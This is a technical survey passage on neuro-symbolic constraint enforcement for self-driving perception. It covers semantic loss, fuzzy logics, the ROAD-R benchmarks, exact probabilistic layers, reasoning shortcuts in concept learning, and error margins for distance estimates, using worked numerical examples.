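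Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to logical rules. The network gives each label $i$ a probability $p_i$. Treating the labels as independent, the loss adds up the probability of every combination that satisfies the rule $K$ and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\log \sum_{y \,\models\, K}\; \prod_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

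Under the rule "pedestrian implies stop", the only forbidden combination is a pedestrian without a stop. If both probabilities are 0.6, this combination has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.76, so the loss is −ln 0.76 ≈ 0.27. Gradient descent then raises the stop probability, but it also lowers the pedestrian probability, about two-thirds as strongly. The car can therefore satisfy the rule more often by detecting fewer pedestrians, unless labelled examples counteract this.

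A low semantic loss can still rule out a violation on a particular input. Suppose the car registers a pedestrian when the predicted probability of one is 0.5 or more, and stops when the predicted probability of stopping is 0.7 or more. It can break the rule only if the forbidden combination has a probability above 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so a loss below 0.16 means it does not break the rule on that input. The loss may be higher on the next image, so this result does not carry over.

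*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) treats semantic loss as a soft constraint and finds that it had little effect on accuracy in most tests. In those tests, the average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by at most 0.02. The paper suggests that ordinary training already gives invalid combinations a low probability. Gains were larger on heavily constrained tasks, reaching 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku.

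### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, so "not $a$" becomes $1-a$. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) compares the three most common versions, which differ in how they compute "and" and "or". Each version computes a degree of truth for "pedestrian implies stop" by treating it as "no pedestrian, or stop".

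| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | Score of "pedestrian implies stop" at 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a+b-1,\,0)$ | $\min(a+b,\,1)$ | 1 |
| Product | $ab$ | $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.76 |

Under Łukasiewicz logic the rule is fully true, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and a loss built on it is zero. But with thresholds of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.7 for stop, the car detects a pedestrian and drives on. Further training on this rule would not help, because the loss is already at its minimum. The product score matches the probability in the semantic loss, so a score of 0.85 or more rules out a violation at these thresholds, while no Łukasiewicz score can rule one out.

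Some properties of classical logic are lost in this translation. Soundness means that a formula scores 1 (completely true) only if it is true. Łukasiewicz logic is not sound, since "$a$ or $b$" scores 1 when $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4, though neither is completely true. Idempotence means that "$a$ and $a$" has the same value as $a$. The product version is not idempotent, because stating a rule with a score of 0.76 twice lowers the total to 0.58.

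A logic is shadow-lifting if improving either part of "$a$ and $b$" raises the overall score, which matters more for training than for logic. Gödel logic takes the minimum, so if the parts score 0.2 and 0.6, raising the 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the overall score at 0.2. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) reports that the product version and DL2, a logic designed for training networks, are both sound and shadow-lifting. But DL2 is not idempotent, and it cannot compute the value of "not $a$" from the value of $a$ alone.

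*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) repeated much of this analysis in the proof checker Coq. The formalisation exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs, including an attempt to prove the soundness of another fuzzy logic, Yager's, which is not sound. The paper treats soundness and shadow-lifting as strictly desirable, which counts against Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) extended the work and again found no differentiable logic with all the desirable properties. Soundness is also a weaker assurance than its name suggests, because it applies only to scores of exactly 1, which a network with sigmoid outputs approaches but, in exact arithmetic, never reaches.

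### ROAD-R

The main test of these losses on real driving data uses a dataset of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, filmed from a car in Oxford. Each road user or traffic light has a box around it and one or more of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". Most of the rules forbid two labels from applying together. All the rules together reduce the possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to 4,985,868.

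The rule set included only rules that every human annotation satisfied. It excluded "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians break that rule. It also excluded the rule that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect annotations violated it.

Six detection models trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of predictions at every threshold tested, and in up to 99 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. Better accuracy did not mean fewer violations. Some violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones. The typical prediction broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, one requiring an agent and one requiring a location for anything that is not a traffic light. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

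Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained each model with a fuzzy loss, trying all three logics and three penalty weights. Accuracy usually improved, but the number of predictions that broke a rule never fell significantly. A Łukasiewicz loss can miss a violation even when all labels share one threshold. For example, another of their rules requires anything that is crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the model gives crossing 0.6 and pedestrian and cyclist 0.3 each, the rule's score is (1 − 0.6) + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, so it counts as fully true. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts something crossing that is neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist.

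The researchers guaranteed compliance by passing each prediction to a solver that changes labels until all 243 rules hold. Finding the smallest such change is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every possible set of rules, but on these rules the solver took about a millisecond at most. Changing as few labels as possible made every model less accurate. Penalizing changes more heavily for labels that a model usually gets right avoided this loss.

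The most accurate combination used both a Łukasiewicz loss and the solver. The loss raised one model's score from 30.78 to 31.78 on a standard detection measure that runs to 100, and the solver raised it to 31.81. Nearly all of the gain came from the loss, but only the solver guarantees that the output is consistent. A corrected traffic light is never labelled both red and green, though it may still be labelled the wrong colour.

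Later work on the dataset has followed both approaches. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz reduced the memory needed for fuzzy losses to under 25 GiB. They estimate that the standard method needs over 100 GiB. The losses helped most when labelled data were scarce. With a fifth of the labels, Gödel logic raised accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8. With all the labels, only Łukasiewicz logic helped, by about one point. Product logic made almost no difference despite having better logical properties, so those properties are a poor guide to accuracy on this task.

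Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, instead attach a layer that corrects the labels both during and after training. The layer guarantees that the labels obey all 243 rules, and it raised average accuracy from 28.8 to 30.3. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reports that a newer detector obeyed all the rules in 27.5 per cent of frames, and that adding NeuPSL, a system that reasons with degrees of truth, raised this to 100 per cent. The 100 per cent is a test result, not a guarantee for every input. *NeuPSL* (2022) acknowledges that its relaxation may overlook requirements of the original problem, such as a value having to be a whole number.

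Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, adapted the rules to a larger American dataset, bringing the total to 251 rules. They first used the rules to check the human annotations and corrected 6,276 of the labelled tracks. This let them include the rule about moving towards and away that had to be left out of ROAD-R. When they trained detectors with a fuzzy loss, accuracy improved most on the location labels, with Gödel logic.

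### Linearised constraints and neural surrogates

Some relaxations run in the finished system. A projection layer handles straight-line limits quickly, so engineers may replace a curved limit with its tangent at the current output. Take the constraint $y^2 \le 1$ and a raw output of 2. With $g(y) = y^2 - 1$, the value at 2 is 3 and the slope is 4, so the linearised constraint is

$$3 + 4(y - 2) \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \le 1.25.$$

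Suppose a layer must enforce $y^2 \le 1$ but uses a linear approximation of this constraint, taken at the raw output. If the raw output is 2, the layer returns 1.25, whose square is 1.5625, so the output still breaks the original constraint. Repeating the step gives 1.025 and then 1.0003, which are still slightly too large. The tangent of an upward-curving function lies below it, so the linearised limit is too loose. For a downward-curving function, the linearised limit is stricter than necessary, which is safe. For example, $y^2 \ge 1$ can be written as $-y^2 \le -1$, and linearising it at a raw output of 0.5 gives $y \ge 1.25$. Engineers can therefore keep a guarantee if they know which way the constraint curves.

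In *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026) linearise nonlinear constraints in this way before projecting. Between 98.7 and 99.4 per cent of their predictions about materials, molecules and climate satisfied all hard constraints. The figure was 87 to 92 per cent for networks trained with penalties and 100 per cent for a layer that enforces the constraints exactly. Alam and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the solver's limited precision. But the violations averaged 0.001 to 0.003, far above the solver's tolerance of 0.000001, so linearisation may account for some of them.

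Engineers also replace slow explicit code with a neural surrogate, a network trained to imitate the code. Lee mentions this as a way to make fused systems faster. The surrogate is differentiable, but the proof covers only the original code. If a surrogate for the stopping-distance calculation returns 33 m instead of 35 m, the car brakes 2 m too late and hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. Adding a 2 m margin restores the guarantee only if somebody has proved that the surrogate never underestimates by more than 2 m. A surrogate that only supplies gradients needs no such proof, as long as the original code makes the decision on the road.

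### Exact probabilities

A rule can also become differentiable without becoming looser. DeepProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, takes the outputs of a network as the probabilities of basic facts and computes the exact probability of any conclusion. Suppose the program says to stop if there is a pedestrian and to stop if there is a red light, and the network gives these facts independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Three of the four combinations require a stop:

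$$P(\text{stop}) = 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$$

Each rule still either holds or fails in each combination, but the total varies smoothly with the network's outputs. The total's derivative with respect to the pedestrian probability is 0.7. *NeSyA* (2024) compared probabilities with fuzzy values on a simple synthetic driving task and found the probabilistic system much more robust. The task used emojis to represent facts such as "tired" or "blocked".

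Exact inference ensures that the probability of stopping is at least the probability of a pedestrian, whatever the network's weights are. If the car uses the same threshold for both, it always stops when it registers a pedestrian. Separate thresholds can break this rule even though the inference is exact. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for stopping. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.6 and there is no red light, the probability of stopping is also 0.6, so the car registers the pedestrian but drives on.

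A semantic probabilistic layer avoids this by making one decision about all the labels together. It sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \models K]}{\sum_{y' \models K} q(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution computed from the network's outputs, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \models K]$ is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for forbidden ones. Suppose the rule is "pedestrian implies stop" and the network gives "pedestrian" and "stop" a probability of 0.6 each. The layer removes the 0.24 for a pedestrian without a stop and divides the rest by 0.76. A pedestrian with a stop gets 0.47, a stop with no pedestrian 0.32, and neither 0.21. The car takes the most probable combination and stops. The layer satisfies the general condition for a guarantee that survives training, because no weights can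 give a forbidden combination a positive probability. The guarantee requires the network to leave some probability for at least one allowed combination, and the computer not to round it to zero.

Both methods need more computation because they are exact. With $n$ yes-or-no labels there are $2^n$ combinations, and exact inference in DeepProbLog is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. According to *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026), semantic loss and semantic probabilistic layers both compile the rules into a circuit, a network of sums and products that shares repeated calculations. The circuit stays small for some sets of rules but grows exponentially for others.

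*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) measured training time on sums of handwritten digits. With two digits, one pass through the training data took 58 seconds with DeepProbLog and 4 seconds with a semantic probabilistic layer. With 16 digits, both exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. Approximate methods could handle more digits by, for example, keeping only the most probable proofs or training a surrogate for the counting step, but they lost the guarantee. On a harder task, finding a path across a 30 × 30 map, the approximate methods that finished produced valid paths about 6 per cent of the time, no better than a plain network.

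Their own layer, CASPER, sets one variable at a time. Before training, a program works out which choices would leave a later variable with no allowed value. At run time the layer picks the most probable value from the remaining choices, so the output always satisfies the rules. It handled sums of 1,024 digits, taking 240 seconds per pass, and produced a valid path on every 30 × 30 map. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, only 9.4 per cent of paths were valid.

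The preparation can still take exponential time when many variables constrain one another. Setting variables one at a time can also miss the most probable allowed combination, because early choices restrict later ones. On the 30 × 30 maps, only 12 per cent of CASPER's paths were optimal, though that was about twice the share of the best competing method.

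## When training changes what the explicit part's inputs mean

A layer that enforces "pedestrian implies stop" guarantees that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian". People reading the rule take the word to mean a person in the road, but the rule doesn't enforce that meaning. If the training data contain only images and correct actions, the network can learn to output "pedestrian" for anything that leads to the correct action. The guarantee still holds, but engineers can be wrong to conclude from it that the car will stop for a person in the road.

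### Correct outputs and correct symbols

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call a fused system output correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if the values at the interface match what the input shows. Their main example is a system that adds two handwritten digits. If it reads a 3 and a 5 both as 4, it still answers 8, so it is output correct but not symbol correct.

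The difference limits what a proof can establish. For non-negative numbers, $a + b$ is provably at least as large as $a$. If the system is symbol correct, this is a fact about the handwritten digits. Otherwise, as Bembenek and Murray put it, the claim covers only the "perceived" digits. Replacing the addition with subtraction also exposes the error, because the system then computes 4 − 4 = 0 instead of 3 − 5 = −2.

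The same distinction determines whether the general condition for a surviving guarantee applies. "The car stops if the network outputs 'pedestrian'" is true for every possible network output, so it holds for all weights. But nobody can prove from the rule alone that the car stops if there is a pedestrian, because that claim is false for some network outputs.

Bembenek and Murray show that training on final answers cannot guarantee symbol correctness in general, however much data there is. Take a system that reads two handwritten bits and reports whether they differ. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system's answers are all still right, so they cannot be used to tell which reading people intend. The result assumes that the network gets no other information about the symbols, for example from earlier training on labelled digits.

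### Twenty-seven readings of one rule

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) survey research on this problem, which they call a reasoning shortcut. A system takes one when it gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols, which they call concepts. In one of their examples, a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

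With two yes-or-no concepts there are four possible situations. A remapping assigns to each real situation the symbols that the network outputs for it.

| Real situation | Correct action | Outputs that produce this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |

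The first row allows one choice and each of the others allows three, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ remappings give the correct action every time. One is the intended reading and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, if $M$ combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of remappings by $M^M$.

Gradient descent does not inherently favour the intended meaning of the explicit part's inputs. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the pedestrian and 0.3 to the red light, as in the DeepProbLog example. The probability of stopping rises with both, with derivatives of 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, so training on the correct label "stop" also raises the probability of a red light that isn't there. If the two probabilities start the other way round, the derivatives swap too, and the red light has the larger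 one, so an early confusion can reinforce itself.

The car acts correctly despite the confusion until the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs only "red light", and the new rule lets the ambulance continue. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though every step of the logical inference is valid.

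Not every shortcut is this dangerous. In an emergency the ambulance stops exactly when the network outputs "pedestrian", so the 27 remappings divide as follows:

- 15 make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation;
- 8 never do, but make it stop needlessly at a red light;
- 4, including the intended one, give the right action in all four situations.

Under the original rule, no test of the car's actions can tell the 15 from the 4. The car's explanations might reveal a shortcut, but only if somebody compares them with the images. For example, a car with a shortcut may report that it stopped for a red light on a road without traffic lights.

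### When shortcuts exist

Let $g$ be the real situation, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network outputs for it, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an action. Marconato and colleagues give the number of shortcuts as

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} \;-\; 1$$

where the sum runs over all remappings that the network can learn. The formula assumes that each image shows one definite situation and that each situation has one correct action. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same output for the same situation.

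The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, the network's architecture and the loss. If the action labels also recorded the reason for stopping, each label would match a single combination of concepts and the 26 shortcuts would disappear. If the training data contained no image with both a pedestrian and a red light, nothing would constrain the network's output for that situation, and the number of remappings that fit the data would rise to $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$. Nine of them would make the car drive on when a pedestrian and a red light appear together, even under the original rule.

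Architecture can help as much as data. Suppose one network receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and another only the part with the road, so neither can react to the other's object. When the road is empty and the light is green, both must output "no", because the car has to go. When only one object is present, the network that receives it must output "yes", because the other can't, which leaves only the intended reading. But the engineers need a reliable way to cut the image into the right parts.

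*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The network can swap two concepts if the rules treat them alike, as this rule does with pedestrians and red lights. Arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, can also let the network shift every value by the same amount.

Removing all deterministic shortcuts can still leave mixed ones, in which the network spreads its probability over several readings. With exact probabilistic inference, the mixed ones are removed too, because a mixture of two concept combinations with different answers never makes either answer certain. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that under this condition, and with unlimited data, a system with no deterministic shortcuts and the best possible fit to the labels must have learned the intended concepts.

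A second line of theory concerns whether a small error on the final answers implies a small error on the concepts. It uses the number of concept combinations that contradict each label, averaged over the training labels. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so with equal numbers of each the average is 2. The theorem shows that if this average is below the total number of combinations minus one, which is 3 here, some network has no error on the labels but an unlimited error on the concepts.

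Label accuracy alone cannot bound concept error. Suppose that, for an image of a pedestrian, the network gives probability $\varepsilon$ to "pedestrian only" and $1-\varepsilon$ to "red light only". Both mean stop, so the car stops with certainty and the label loss is zero. The concept loss is $-\ln \varepsilon$, which is 6.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training will find it, but Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmarks on which ordinary training did produce shortcuts.

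There is a positive result for a narrower class of systems. Suppose the input consists of $k$ separate objects, such as handwritten digits, and the same network reads each of them alone. Suppose also that the rule gives different answers for $k$ copies of one value and $k$ copies of another. Addition passes this test for two bits, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. The rule "do the bits differ?" fails it, because the answer is no for two zeros and for two ones. If a rule passes, then as the label error $R_Y$ approaches zero, the concept error $R_C$ satisfies

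$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big)$$

The network can then learn the concepts from final answers, provided it can represent the correct reading and its family of classifiers has finite complexity. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted concept error and $k$ is the number of objects. Halving that error takes about 4 times as many examples with two objects and 32 times as many with five. The result does not cover a network that reads all its concepts from one dashcam image, and Marconato and colleagues describe extending it to wider classes of networks as an open problem.

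### Driving experiments

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks in which shortcuts occur, with a program that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a network. For the rule that takes the exclusive-or of three bits, the program counted 24 shortcuts when the training data included every combination of bits and 192 when the data included only one example.

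Two of the tasks concern driving. BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images, about 16,000 of them for training, labelled with which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It also labels 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles, which researchers can hide during training and use afterwards to check what the network learned. SDD-OIA has the same actions and similar rules but uses computer-generated scenes, so researchers can create new situations, including ones where the emergency rule applies.

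Bortolotti and colleagues trained five systems on SDD-OIA and tested them under the emergency rule. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact probabilities) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model (learned linear rule) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
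| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network based on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both chose actions much better than they identified concepts. If they had identified the concepts correctly, replacing the rule would not have lowered their scores, but DeepProbLog's score fell by 0.18 and Logic Tensor Networks' by 0.10. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept score because it also trained on about 700 examples with concept labels.

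The last column, however, is an imperfect measure of shortcuts. The CLIP-based network had the lowest concept score but the highest score under the emergency rule, although it contains no rule to replace. Such a network can still be right wherever the old and new rules require the same action. The concept scores of the last two systems are also less reliable, because the researchers had to extract concepts from inside the networks with a method that adds noise.

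The best evidence on real images comes from Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*. They trained DeepProbLog on the action labels of BDD-OIA, and it scored 72 per cent on actions but 34 per cent on concepts. It was also badly overconfident about the concepts. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, was 84 per cent on them, so the network's confidence was almost useless for spotting wrong concepts.

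Some of the missing 66 points must be ordinary recognition errors, since dashcam images are hard to interpret and the action score was also far from perfect. The experiment does not separate these errors from shortcuts. Either way, a proof about DeepProbLog's rules would guarantee very little about the street in these images.

### Concept labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. If every training image in the example had a correct pedestrian label, only 4 of the 27 remappings would remain. All 4 identify pedestrians correctly, but they can still misidentify red lights when a pedestrian is present.

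Partial labelling helps much less. If the engineers label both concepts, but only in images with a pedestrian and no red light, 9 remappings remain. In 3 of them, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian when there is also a red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the labels have to cover every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. They also report that concept labels prevented shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple shapes but not in BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models could supply the labels more cheaply, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

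Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. If the training data include emergencies, with the correct action for each of the four situations, the same 4 remappings remain as with full pedestrian labels. This avoids labeling pedestrians but requires collecting examples of correct driving in emergencies, including ones with people in the road.

An extra task rules out a wrong reading of the inputs only if that reading gives wrong answers on the task. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network that learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Adding the label "is the first digit larger?" still permits a wrong reading, with 4 read as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Adding the product instead, as they recommend, still lets 4 and 5 trade places, because the swap changes neither their sum nor their product. Their claim that only the intended reading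 then remains is therefore wrong for these two examples. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the intended reading.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduce the number of labels by using prototypes. Their network converts each image into a point $\mathbf{z}$ in a space with many dimensions. The prototype $\mathbf{p}_c$ of a concept $c$ is the average of the points for its few labelled examples. For a new image, the network gives each concept a probability that falls with the distance to its prototype:

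$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_{c'}\|^2}}$$

During training, the rule still favours assigning each image to any concept that gives the right answer, but it more strongly favours concepts whose labelled examples resemble the image. If each concept's images form a separate cluster, one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The theorem behind this result assumes this separation, which training does not guarantee.

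On a digit-addition task designed to cause shortcuts, labelling one image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images and over 150 altered copies gave a score of only 0.55. Labelling every image that contained a 4 or a 9 gave a score of 0.01, which rose to 0.98 when the network was also made to reconstruct its input and to use all concepts equally often.

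Prototypes helped much less on real roads. With 126 fully labelled images from BDD-OIA, the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and the spread between runs was about 0.15 in each case. The network did use a wider range of concept combinations than before. The starting score of 0.08 is far below the 0.34 in the BEARS experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that methods of this kind need a new hand-written loss for each task.

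### Systems that signal their own ambiguity

BEARS is meant to make shortcuts visible rather than remove them. It trains several networks one after another. Each must produce correct actions, and the loss rewards concept predictions that differ from those of the earlier networks. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives each of these two concepts a probability of one half, but confidence stays high for green lights, which the networks classify the same way.

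A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each concept an independent probability. If "pedestrian" and "red light" both get 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.25, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.75, which training penalises. An average of networks can put half its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only", which keeps the probability of stopping at 1.

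On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error on all concepts together from 84 to 58 per cent. On the concepts that determine whether to go forward or stop, the error fell from 75 to 14 per cent. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble, and Marconato and colleagues found 5 to 10 sufficient. BEARS's uncertainty can also help choose which objects to label. On a task with coloured shapes, labelling the 50 objects BEARS was least certain about raised concept accuracy above 90 per cent. Accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of an ordinary DeepProbLog network.

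An ambulance could use this signal by passing a red light only if the pedestrian probability is below, say, 0.05. If it relied on one network that was confident in its shortcut, it would drive at the pedestrian, but if the group's average was 0.5, it would stop. This is still not a guarantee, because all the networks in the group might have learned the same shortcut. Ruling that out could take as many networks as there are shortcuts.

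| Remedy | What it requires | Remappings left in the example | Result on BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labels | A label on every training image | 4 | Concept labels did not prevent shortcuts |
| Emergency driving as a second task | Correct actions for all four situations | 4 | Not tested |
| Separate networks for road and traffic light | A reliable way to divide the image | 1 | Not tested |
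| Prototypes for both concepts | A few labelled images and well-separated clusters | 1 | Concept score from 0.08 to 0.16 |
| BEARS | Training 5 to 10 networks | 27, with a warning | Calibration error from 84 to 58 per cent |

### Distances and other continuous inputs

A number at the interface can lose its meaning just as a word can. The braking rule is proved for the true gap $d$, but in the camera car the rule receives an estimate $\hat d$. At 20 m/s, the rule brakes if the gap is 35 m or less. If all training is at this speed, the final command depends only on whether the estimate is above 35 m. A network that outputs 10 m for every gap up to 35 m and 100 m for every longer gap would give the correct command every time.

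At 30 m/s, the car needs 71.25 m to stop. With an obstacle 50 m away, this network still outputs 100 m, so the rule does nothing until the true gap is 35 m. The car then hits the obstacle at 24 m/s. Training at many speeds would determine the scale at many points, much as extra tasks determine the meaning of a symbol.

A proof about the true gap needs a bound on the error. Suppose somebody has established that $|\hat d - d| \le e$. The true gap is then at least $\hat d - e$, and the rule can use this lower value:

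$$\text{brake if } \hat d - e \le d_{\text{stop}}$$

If the car does not brake, then $d \ge \hat d - e > d_{\text{stop}}$, so the original proof applies to the true gap. With an error of up to 2 m, the car brakes when the estimate reaches 37 m. The true gap is then between 35 and 39 m, so keeping the guarantee means the car sometimes brakes up to 4 m early. If the error is up to 10 per cent of the true gap, the lower value is $\hat d/1.1$ and the car brakes at an estimate of 38.5 m. The true gap can then be as long as 42.8 m.

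The same margin works for a safety filter that limits the closing speed to $kh$, where $h$ is the distance beyond the minimum gap. With an estimate $\hat h$, the filter becomes

$$u \le \max\big(0,\; k(\hat h - e)\big)$$

Inside the safe set, this limit is never higher than $kh$, so the invariance proof still holds. Without the zero, too low an estimate could require the car to reverse. Standing still is always safe here because a wrong estimate, unlike an obstacle rolling towards the car, does not shrink the gap.

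Filters that need a speed are harder to protect if they compute it from successive distance estimates. If two estimates taken 0.1 s apart are each off by up to 2 m, the computed speed can be off by as much as 40 m/s. Engineers then need a separate speed sensor or a bound on how quickly the error changes. No margin helps if the network misses the obstacle and supplies no distance.

Engineers usually set $e$ for a camera network by measuring its errors. If they use the largest error in 999 test cases, the chance that the next case exceeds it is at most one in a thousand, provided that case comes from the same source. At ten estimates a second, the error could still exceed $e$ once every 100 seconds on average. An error in a single frame delays braking by 0.1 s, or 2 m of travel at 20 m/s, but fog could cause the same error in every frame.

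This calculation also assumes that the network stays the same. Suppose engineers measure an error of up to 2 m, build a 2 m margin into the rule and then train the whole system to imitate human drivers, using a smooth version of the rule to get gradients. If the drivers start braking at a true gap of 35 m, the system starts too early whenever its estimate is correct. The loss falls if the network outputs 37 m at that gap, so training teaches it to add 2 m, which cancels the margin.

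If the random error of up to 2 m remains, the estimate can now be 4 m too high. The rule may then not brake until the true gap is 33 m, which is 2 m too late. The proof of the rule is still correct, but the measured bound was correct only for the old network. The training loss contained no term that kept the estimate equal to the distance.

Penalizing wrong distances makes this shift smaller but, as with other penalties, sets no limit on the error. Engineers can freeze the distance network, so the old error measurement still applies on the same kinds of road. They can also measure the error again after training, on cases outside the training data.

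A further option is to freeze the old estimate $\hat d_0$ and let training add only a bounded correction, like the one to the braking command:

$$\hat d = \hat d_0 + 0.5\tanh(r)$$

When the network learns $r$, an error bound of 2 m becomes 2.5 m, so the rule has to trigger braking at an estimate of 37.5 m.

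## Static integration and joint training compared

The distance network in the last example learned to add 2 m to its estimates because a loss on braking could change its weights. If the engineers had fixed those weights, the measured error bound would still have been correct, but the car would have kept braking earlier than the human drivers did. For every part of a fused system, engineers have to choose between training it, which may improve the whole system, and leaving it as they checked it.

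### Four arrangements

The general condition for a surviving guarantee has five requirements, and training threatens different ones depending on what it can change.

In static integration, all parts may be frozen, as in a driving agent with fixed weights and a separate guard that checks its commands. Training then changes none of them. Engineers can also train the network on its own task, such as estimating distances, before connecting it. A proof that covers every possible network output does not require them to check the network. If the proof assumes that the distance estimate is within 2 m of the truth, they have to establish that bound for the trained network, and it then holds until somebody retrains the network.

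Training the network through a fixed explicit part also keeps $\phi$ in range, but a bound on the network's error may no longer hold, because a loss on the final output can change what the estimate means. If a relaxation replaced the rule during training, engineers also have to make sure the finished car runs the exact rule. When both parts train, $\phi$ can leave the proved range, as when the assumed braking rate rose from 8 to 10 m/s².

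| Arrangement | What training can change | What engineers must check again | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts frozen | Nothing | Whether conditions of use still match the assumptions | No gain from training |
| Network trained alone, then connected | The network, before connection | Any error bound the proof needs, once | Better at its own task, but not fitted to the explicit part |
| Network trained through a fixed explicit part | The network's outputs and their meaning | The error bound after every update, and that the exact component runs | Lower cost than with the layer added later, in HardNet's steering test |
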